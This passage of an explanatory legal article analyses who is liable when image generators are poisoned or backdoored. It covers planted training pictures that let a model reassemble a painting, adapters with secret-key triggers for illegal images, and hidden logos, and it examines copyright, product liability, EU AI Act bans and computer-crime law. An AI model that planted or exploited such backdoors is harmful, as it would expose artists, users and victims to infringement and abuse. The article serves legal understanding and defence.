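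Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point because it has "potentially far-reaching ramifications". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026, and a lawyers' article of 23 November 2026 still described the appeal as ongoing.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court reached a very different result in *GEMA v OpenAI*. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that this memorization was itself a reproduction under German law. This was also a first-instance judgment, open to appeal.

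The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, proved that particular works could be recovered from the model. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy, so the British judge didn't have to decide whether Stable Diffusion would be one if it had memorized a particular photo. A decision on Getty's appeal might also leave that question open.

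American courts haven't settled the question either. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists claims that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their pictures, and that distributing the model therefore distributes the pictures. In August 2024, a federal judge in California allowed this claim to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

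Someone who plants a whole picture in the training data a hundred times may produce a model that reproduces it from a short prompt, much like the model in the Munich case. A painting split into parts is harder to classify, because the model has learned five elements and five phrases, and a developer could argue that the painting exists only once a user's prompt combines them. The owner could reply that a clean model given the same prompt draws a different harbour, so the details must come from the poisoned model's weights. No court has considered either argument.

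### Who makes the picture?

Most US appeals courts hold someone directly liable only if their own conduct caused the copy, a rule called the volition requirement. A shop that lets customers use its photocopier, for example, doesn't usually infringe when a customer copies a book. In *VHT v. Zillow*, a 2019 case about house photos on a property website, the Ninth Circuit considered whether the company had chosen the material, instigated the copying or controlled it beyond running the site. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in California, where the suits against Midjourney are pending.

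The requirement is well established, but how it applies to generators is disputed. A developer can argue that the user caused the copying by requesting the image. The studios can reply that Midjourney chose the training pictures and built the system that generates the characters. The Munich court held OpenAI, rather than the users who had typed simple prompts, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. That case is also about text, and the adviser's opinion doesn't bind the court.

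Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Infringement-on-Demand?* (2026) describes a similar dispute over T-shirts. Anonymous users upload designs to Amazon, which calls itself the seller and prints a shirt only when a customer orders one. The owners of copied designs sued Amazon rather than the uploaders. In October 2026, an Ohio judge decided part of the case and left the rest for trial.

Liability probably depends heavily on how much of the output the user chose. A user who describes all five elements of the harbour painting has contributed much of its content, but it is harder for the developer to blame a user who asked only for a backpack and got one with a logo.

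### When users infringe and the developer only helps

If the user makes the copy, the owner can still try to hold the developer responsible for the user's act. The Supreme Court made this harder in March 2026 with *Cox v. Sony*, a case about internet subscribers who had downloaded music illegally. Their provider, Cox, had kept many of them connected despite repeated warnings, and a jury had awarded the record companies a billion dollars. The justices unanimously reversed the verdict. Seven of them held that contributory infringement requires intent, which an owner can prove only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

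Lower courts disagree about how much of the older rule still applies after *Cox*. Under that rule, a party was liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the Supreme Court seems to have rejected the rule. Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026) describes a November 2026 order in which a judge read *Cox* more narrowly. In that case, the clothing brand Stussy accuses the online retailer Shein of encouraging suppliers to copy its designs, partly by sending them data on what customers wanted. The judge let the claim proceed but agreed that merely knowing about infringement and failing to stop it no longer creates liability.

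Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are fighting Midjourney over the same issue in a case about pictures of film characters. Midjourney asked the court in July 2026 to dismiss the contributory claim because of *Cox*. The studios replied in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). At a hearing on 23 November, the judge said he was inclined to let the studios pursue this theory, though his remarks were not a ruling (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*). One disputed point was how Midjourney's public picture gallery works.

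Vicarious liability, the other form of secondary liability, doesn't require knowledge. It applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and could have supervised it. In *Cox*, a lower court had found no direct profit because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that finding. Midjourney also charges a monthly fee. But the studios can argue that famous characters attract subscribers, and a generator can block prompts more easily than an internet provider can inspect downloads.

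A developer that doesn't know about the poison can't have intended the result, so the contributory claim would almost certainly fail. The owner would need to rely mainly on direct infringement, which for the generated pictures depends on volition.

### From the developer to the poisoner

The table applies these rules to a poisoned model that copies the work of an artist who had nothing to do with the poisoning.

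| Possible defendant | Strongest copyright claim | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who trained on planted pictures | Copied the pieces and produced the painting | Training was fair use, and the user made the output |
| Someone who fine-tuned the model on a poisoned dataset | The same, with a dataset small enough to check by eye | The same |
| Website that hosts the model or adapter | Distributes a copy, if the weights contain one | The weights contain no copy, or the site removed the file after a complaint |
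| User who typed the prompt | Made the copy, and perhaps published it | Had no reason to know it was one, which only reduces damages |
| Poisoner | Copied pieces of the work and meant others to complete the copy | None that looks promising |

The host's second defense relies on a US law that protects websites from damages for material uploaded by users, if the sites remove it after a valid complaint and have a policy against repeat infringers. No court is known to have decided whether the law covers a model whose weights reproduce a work.

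The poisoner is the easiest of the five to hold liable but probably the hardest to find, so most rights owners would sue the developer instead. The Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) gives two reasons for suing developers that don't depend on poisoning. Developers have money, and suing one company is simpler than suing thousands of users. The illustrator Axel Scheffler has threatened to sue AI companies in German courts over generated pictures of the Gruffalo, a character from children's books.

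Someone who fine-tunes a model is in a weaker legal position than the original developer because they might train on only a few hundred pictures, which they could check in an afternoon. Checking wouldn't reveal a well-hidden piece of a protected work, but strict liability applies even to people who were careful.

### Getty's watermark and planted logos

In a trademark case, the brand's owner has to show that the defendant used the mark in trade in a way the law forbids, typically because people might be confused about who is behind a product. Unlike in a copyright case, it doesn't matter whether the logo came from the training data.

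Getty won the trademark part of its British case, but only narrowly. Stable Diffusion had learned to imitate the watermarks on preview pictures from Getty and its iStock brand. According to the law firm CMS, the infringement consisted of isolated, past reproductions of the iStock watermark and, for version 2.1, the Getty Images watermark. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", as Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports, and said she couldn't tell whether such pictures were widespread. She had no evidence that any British user had generated a watermark with two later versions of the model.

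Stability argued that users were responsible. Tobitt reports Getty's view that the court instead held the model's provider responsible, because the provider controls the training images. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, according to Mondaq.

This weakens the position of a developer with a poisoned model. The developer controls the training data, at least in the sense that it could have filtered the pictures, and the attacker's deception probably wouldn't be a defence. But confusion would be harder to prove for a small logo on a generated backpack, which suggests less about the picture's source than a Getty watermark across the picture does. No court has ruled on a logo that an attacker planted.

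A brand that planted its own logo would have trouble complaining that the logo appeared. A company is more likely to bring a claim if someone else planted its logo, for example on low-quality goods or next to something offensive.

### An owner who poisons a dataset in order to sue

Suppose the harbour painter registers the painting with the US Copyright Office, then carries out the plan Wang and colleagues had in mind for SilentBadDiffusion, planting 118 pictures at lapsed web addresses. A company trains a model on those pictures, and the painter gets the model to draw a copy of the painting and sues the company.

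The painter seems at first to have a strong case. They own the copyright, the company downloaded pieces of the painting, and its model now generates an image very close to the whole. The company's ignorance is no defence. If nobody discovered the poisoning, the company might well settle.

The company wouldn't have to pay much, however. Statutory damages are counted per work, not per copy, so the limit for one painting is $30,000 unless the infringement was wilful, and it's hard to see how an unwitting developer's could be. Twenty paintings would raise the limit to $600,000 but would require about 2,400 planted pictures. The owner could instead claim their actual losses, which would be small if nobody else generated a copy. They could also ask a judge to forbid further copying, which might be expensive for the company if it had to retrain the model. But Getty dropped its claim over Stable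 Diffusion's outputs after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts, and the company could offer the painter the same.

Consent would be the company's best defence. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a lawyer named Blake Field put 51 of his writings on his own website, knowing that Google would store copies and show them to users. He could have prevented this with a simple instruction in the page's code, but he allowed it and then claimed $2.55 million. The judge found that he had set out to manufacture a claim. Google won on several grounds, including implied licence and fair use. It also won on the volition requirement, because users requested the stored copies.

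The painter's case differs because Field published whole works and Google's practice was well known. The painter could argue that publishing a picture of a lighthouse among tulips permits a company, at most, to train on that picture, not to sell the whole painting. That argument looks weak when the painter planted the pictures so that the model would draw the whole painting. Even without a licence, the company could rely on estoppel, which stops people from suing over conduct they deliberately brought about while the other side didn't know the facts. Google also won on this ground.

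The company could also plead unclean hands, a defence against claimants who acted in bad faith in the matter they are suing over. US courts rarely accept it in copyright cases, and it traditionally blocks injunctions rather than damages.

Fraud is the greater danger for the painter. Two American lawyers, Paul Hansmeier and John Steele, had pornographic films uploaded to file-sharing sites, sued people who downloaded them, and hid their own role from the courts. Both pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering, and in 2019 Hansmeier was sentenced to 14 years in prison and Steele to five. A painter who told a court that a company had taken the painting but didn't mention the 118 planted pictures would be doing something similar.

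### Copies that only the claimant can produce

The company could also argue that the painter made the copy, because the painter both planted the pieces and typed the prompt. An owner can't infringe their own copyright.

Owners may still test whether a business copies their work. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo*, a portrait company sent an investigator to a photo lab with protected photos. The lab copied them, and in 1994 the Eighth Circuit held it liable even though the company's own investigator had placed the order. But that investigator was testing something the lab already did for its customers, whereas the painter created the behaviour they then claimed to have discovered.

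OpenAI has made a milder version of this argument against *The New York Times*, in a case about text. In February 2024, it accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" ChatGPT. It claimed that the chatbot reproduced articles only after tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that normal users wouldn't write. In April 2025, the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead and left this argument for later. OpenAI's argument is weaker than the company's argument against the painter would be, because the newspaper didn't plant its articles in order to have them copied.

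The company's records could show whether anyone else ever got the painting. If the only prompt that names all five elements came from the painter's account, a judge might conclude that the public never received a copy. The court in the OpenAI case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations, partly so that the claimants could look for copies produced in ordinary use.

The training data could also expose the plan. In September 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image generator. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the copy must include captions and metadata, and someone must swear that nothing is missing. If the painter sued and a company collected its data this thoroughly, it could find 118 pictures with pieces of the same painting, see which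 addresses they came from and ask who had bought those addresses. Wang and colleagues told Midjourney and OpenAI about their attack before publication, so both companies would know what to look for.

The company would also want to search the painter's files. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that when Midjourney made similar requests, the magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some information about their own use of AI but rejected broader requests as irrelevant or privileged. Evidence that the painter had bought the web addresses would give the company a much more specific reason to ask.

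Proof of poisoning might not end the case. Wang and colleagues assume that the model was not trained on the protected work before the attack. If the company had also downloaded the complete painting from the painter's website, the painter might still have a valid claim about that copy, despite having poisoned the model.

### Near access-freeness

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by proving that its model couldn't have copied the painting. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a mathematical standard for this, called near access-freeness. It compares the model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work. The model p meets the standard for a prompt x and a work C if, for every picture y,

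p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the chance that the model draws y, safe(y | x) is the same chance for the model trained without C, and k is a small number. If the safe model would draw the painting once in a trillion attempts and k is 10, the real model draws it at most 1,024 times in a trillion, or about once in a billion. A copy would then be almost as unlikely as if the developer had never had access to the work, and independent creation isn't infringement.

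One way to meet the standard is to divide the training data into two parts so that the work appears in only one of them. The developer trains a model on each part, q₁ and q₂, and combines them:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At least one of the two models has never seen the painting and would almost never draw it, so the combined model almost never draws it either. Here k is log₂(1/Z), which is small when the two models mostly agree.

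A painting split across many planted pictures undermines both steps. If the developer divides the data in two at random, each half gets about 59 of the 118 planted pictures, and both models may learn to assemble the painting. Taking the lower of two high probabilities then gives no protection. A developer who didn't know which pictures were planted would need to divide the data into 119 parts to be sure that at least one was clean.

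The phrase "trained without the work" in the definition also becomes ambiguous. If it excludes only close copies of the whole painting, the safe model trains on all the planted pieces and also learns to copy the painting. If it does so in, say, 15% of its pictures, the standard allows the real model to copy the painting 15% of the time, even with k at zero. If the phrase also excludes pictures that contain a piece of the work, the guarantee limits copying again, but the developer first has to find all those pieces.

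The disguised pictures of Lu and colleagues cause the same problem. A developer who removes every visible copy of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* from the training data would miss the house sketch that hides the painting, and the "safe" model would learn from it.

No court is known to have adopted near access-freeness, and a court wouldn't need it to find infringement. The basic comparison behind near access-freeness could still help a company the painter has sued. After finding the planted pictures, the company can retrain the model without them, using the same settings, and enter the painter's prompt again. If the copies disappear, that is good evidence that the painter's own pictures caused them.

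## Who answers for explicit images, hidden advertising and other harm?

A developer can infringe copyright without knowing it, but other claims over a poisoned generator are often harder to win. Criminal offences usually require knowledge or intent. Product liability in the EU requires neither but covers only a few kinds of damage. No court is known to have applied these rules to a poisoned image generator, so lawyers would have to reason from general principles.

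Three invented cases show how such harm might happen. A parent asks an online image service for a cat and gets a nude figure because the service runs a poisoned model. An agency uses a downloaded adapter for a hiking-boot campaign, and a sports brand's logo ends up on the posters. An adapter on a sharing platform makes harmless oil paintings for most users, but customers who have bought a secret key use it to make illegal sexual images.

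### The parent's claim in the EU

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older ones.

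Software now counts as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but information, such as the content of a media file, does not. The company could therefore argue that the parent is only complaining about a picture's content. In a 2021 case, *Krone*, the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because its health tip had injured a reader. But the parent can reply that the program malfunctioned, which is a different complaint from bad advice in an article.

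A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public can rightly expect, and courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account. The parent would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage, the court must presume a defect unless the company disproves it. A nude figure in response to "a photo of a cat" looks like an obvious malfunction. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the parent only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works.

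Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, for example when an attacker exploits a security weakness. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

The company could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so published research on backdoors counts against the company even if it never read it. The defence would be stronger for a trigger defined by meaning, which most of the tested detectors missed, than for a common word that a few hundred test prompts would have exposed. EU countries can restrict this defence for certain products.

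The parent would probably lose because the directive doesn't cover this kind of harm. It covers death and injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognized, and shock at one picture isn't. Someone who receives a hateful caricature of their own religious group would probably lose too, because discrimination alone doesn't create a claim.

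The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a paid service, the company is liable for the model's defects, but the volunteer who published it is not. The European Union describes open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, change and pass on, so being free to download isn't enough, and a model whose licence forbids some uses might not qualify. A model that a company gives away to attract paying customers might not qualify either.

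### Which systems must resist poisoning?

A court must also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. This would cover planted pictures and a poisoned base model.

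But Article 15 applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain products. An ordinary image generator isn't one of them, so the parent couldn't rely on this rule. Even high-risk systems don't have to comply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems with listed uses and August 2028 for those tied to regulated products.

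A separate rule, Article 55, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and protect their models against attacks. It doesn't mention data poisoning by name. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Some large models that handle both text and pictures probably exceed that threshold, but Stable Diffusion's training took far fewer calculations.

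### Negligence and product claims in the US and UK

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, in a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A claim over a poisoned model fits the second case better, because the person suing objects to a faulty program.

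The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault, but it covers "goods", which probably don't include software supplied online. A paying customer can claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality. The customer doesn't have to prove that the supplier was careless, but the usual remedy is only a repair or a partial refund.

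Otherwise the parent would have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care. A well-known American test, from Judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Leaving it out is careless if

B < (P₀ − P₁) · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P₀ and P₁ are the chances of harm without and with it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that testing a downloaded model costs $5,000 and lowers the chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%. The test saves $10,000 on average, so a company that skips it is careless.

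Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows the probabilities for poisoning. A company could argue that the risk was too remote because no attack outside research has been documented. That argument is getting weaker, because researchers have published working attacks since 2023 and have warned several companies directly. To show that it took care, a company would need records of where its data and models came from, which files it verified, which prompts it tested before release, how it filtered generated images and how quickly it responded to complaints.

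The attacker's crime doesn't automatically excuse the company. American courts ask whether the crime was foreseeable, while English courts are more reluctant to hold anyone liable for a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. Even a careless company might owe the parent nothing. English law compensates psychological harm only if it is a recognized psychiatric illness, and most US states restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm.

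### Does Section 230 protect the service?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. It doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

Developers can argue that a generator only recombines other people's pictures at a user's request. Others argue that the model composes a new picture, so its developer helped create it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, take the second view, but their opinion doesn't bind the courts, and no appeals court is known to have decided the question for image generators.

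Poisoning gives the service a slightly better argument for Section 230 immunity than usual, because a stranger planted the content and neither the company nor the parent wanted it. The argument still seems likely to fail, because the company's service produced the nude figure, even though the attacker supplied the training pictures or altered weights. A platform that only hosts a poisoned adapter has a much stronger case, since another person made and uploaded the whole file. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges.

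### A logo in somebody else's campaign

The hiking-boot company can't use the EU's product liability rules, which compensate only natural persons and exclude purely financial loss. Negligence claims for such losses also usually fail in the US and UK. Its best option is to sue the agency for breach of contract, since the agency presumably promised pictures that the company could lawfully use. The agency has little hope of recovering the money from the anonymous person who gave away the adapter. Unless its contract with the company says otherwise, the agency will probably pay for the new posters.

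The sports brand might have a trademark claim, and advertising regulators could object to the posters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the US can act, without proving intent, against advertising that is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. EU law and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 take a similar approach. If the logo makes people think the sports brand produced or sponsored the boots, the company's ignorance is no defence, though a regulator would probably be satisfied if the company withdrew the posters quickly.

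Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the European Commission's guidelines, explains that labelling a deepfake as AI-generated doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. It also explains that, under these rules, a company that merely commissions an agency isn't responsible for labelling the deepfakes the agency makes, but one that chooses the AI tools or directs their use probably is.

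The posters aren't undisclosed advertising in the usual sense, because the sports brand didn't pay the boot company. If the brand had paid the poisoner, it would be secretly promoting itself. EU and UK law prohibit hiding the commercial purpose of a practice if this is likely to affect consumers' decisions. The same rule would apply to an image service that secretly took money to draw a fast-food chain's products.

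A regulator might struggle to prove that hidden advertising affects consumers. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether their planted logos did. The AI Act also bans subliminal and deceptive techniques, but only where they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which a logo on a backpack is very unlikely to do.

### The EU ban on intimate and child-abuse images

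Two new prohibitions in the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026, could cover the secret-key adapter (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). One bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Neither covers the nude figure in the parent's case unless it shows an identifiable person or a child.

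The European Union's amending regulation bans companies from supplying a system only if it is intended to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent. A supplier can therefore break the law without wanting or knowing about the images. A professional user breaks it only by using the system in order to make them.

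The secret key makes the images reproducible, but the supplier of an image service that offers the adapter could argue that it couldn't foresee a hidden function. This argument would be strong before the first report and very weak afterwards, because suppliers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The regulation's introduction lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and filters on prompts and finished images. A service that only blocks words is poorly protected against a secret key. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), another law firm's commentary, suggests that a supplier could hardly show adequate protection with contractual usage limits alone.

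It is less clear whether the ban reaches the person who made the adapter. The ban covers AI systems, and an adapter does nothing until someone adds it to a model. Supplying a system also counts only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity. Someone who sold the secret key would meet that condition, but a hobbyist might not. The developer of the base model could argue that adding an adapter is a "significant technical modification", which would take the result outside the second part of the ban. That argument is debatable when a user can add the adapter with one click.

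Fines for violating the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and people can also complain or go to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

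Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed regulators. If authorities can't quickly stop websites that advertise openly, they are unlikely to find a hidden function in an adapter without a tip-off. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, criticizes lawmakers for rushing the prohibitions through the wrong procedure and for still allowing companies to export banned systems from the EU.

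### When does a person commit a crime?

The AI Act's ban on suppliers is unusual because it does not require knowledge, whereas the main US and UK criminal laws on such images require knowledge or something close to it.

| Law | What it prohibits | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones | Knowledge; for adults, also intent to harm or actual harm |
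| US: federal law on child-abuse images | Producing, distributing or possessing them, including realistic computer-made ones | Knowledge |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Intent, and no reasonable belief in consent |
| UK: Protection of Children Act 1978 | Making an indecent photo of a child, or an image that looks like one | A deliberate act, knowing that the image is or is likely to be indecent and of a child |

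Buyers who use the key to make child-abuse images commit a crime in both countries, as does the poisoner who knowingly helps them. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 also provides for up to five years in prison for making or supplying an image generator adapted to produce such images. An adapter with a hidden function for this purpose seems to fit that description.

A user who gets such an image from a harmless prompt commits no offence by making it, but could commit one by keeping or sharing it. UK law gives people a defence if they received an image without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. US federal law has a defence for people with fewer than three images who promptly destroy them, or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. Forwarding the image to a colleague as evidence could therefore be a crime.

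The platform that hosts the adapter usually has no criminal liability until it knows about the hidden function. EU law also protects hosts from liability for users' files until the hosts learn of illegal content, provided they then act quickly. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires many platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. An adapter isn't an image, though, so a victim could get every picture removed while the adapter that produced them stays online.

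These laws also make it risky to test for hidden functions, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The European Union's amending regulation allows for such testing where national law provides a defence. In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection groups run these tests. Without such permission, a company would be wise to test only for lawful content and leave the rest to specialists.

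### What crimes has the poisoner committed?

Someone who breaks into a developer's account and replaces a model with a poisoned one commits a computer crime almost everywhere. Buying a lapsed web address and putting poisoned pictures there is harder to classify, because the attacker never accesses the developer's computer.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers people who knowingly transmit information and, by doing so, intentionally damage a computer without authorization. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program, which could describe a poisoned model. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorized acts by people who intend to make a program work badly or data unreliable, or who are reckless about whether they do. In both countries, the attacker could argue that the developer chose to download the pictures. No known judgment settles whether that defense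 would work. Artists who use Nightshade on their own work have a stronger form of this argument, since they publish the pictures for people to look at and don't invite anyone to train on them.

Whether poisoning an image generator is fraud depends on the attacker's aim. A poisoned adapter that adds a scammer's web address to pictures is part of an ordinary fraud if the scammer wants to take money from people who visit the site. In the UK, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain money or property or cause someone to lose it. Describing a poisoned adapter as a harmless style file could be such a statement. American wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, which is harder to prove when a brand pays someone to plant its logo, because the money comes from the brand and not from anyone the poisoner deceived.

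Victims can also sue for deceit if they relied on the poisoner's false statement about the file and lost money as a result. Unlike the parent's claim against the service, this one requires proof that the poisoner knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

### Finding the poisoner

None of this helps if nobody can identify the poisoner. An adapter file doesn't reliably reveal who made it, and the account that uploaded it may be tied only to a throwaway email address. Courts in the US and UK can order platforms to hand over their records on an anonymous user. Payment records are probably the best lead, because the poisoner may have paid for web addresses, computing time or advertising, or collected money for a secret key.

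Under the EU's product liability directive, an injured person who can't find a responsible company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable itself. The rule applies to an online platform only if consumers can buy from traders there and would think the product came from the platform or from someone under its control. A free adapter from an anonymous hobbyist wouldn't meet those conditions.

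Identifying the uploader may not be enough either, because they may have unknowingly merged someone else's poisoned adapter into their own. A prosecutor would need evidence that the uploader knew, such as matching clean and poisoned pictures on their computer, test prompts containing the trigger, or messages offering to sell the trigger. A company that discovers poison should therefore save the original file, its fingerprint and the download records before deleting the model, unless the file is illegal to possess, in which case it should call the police first.
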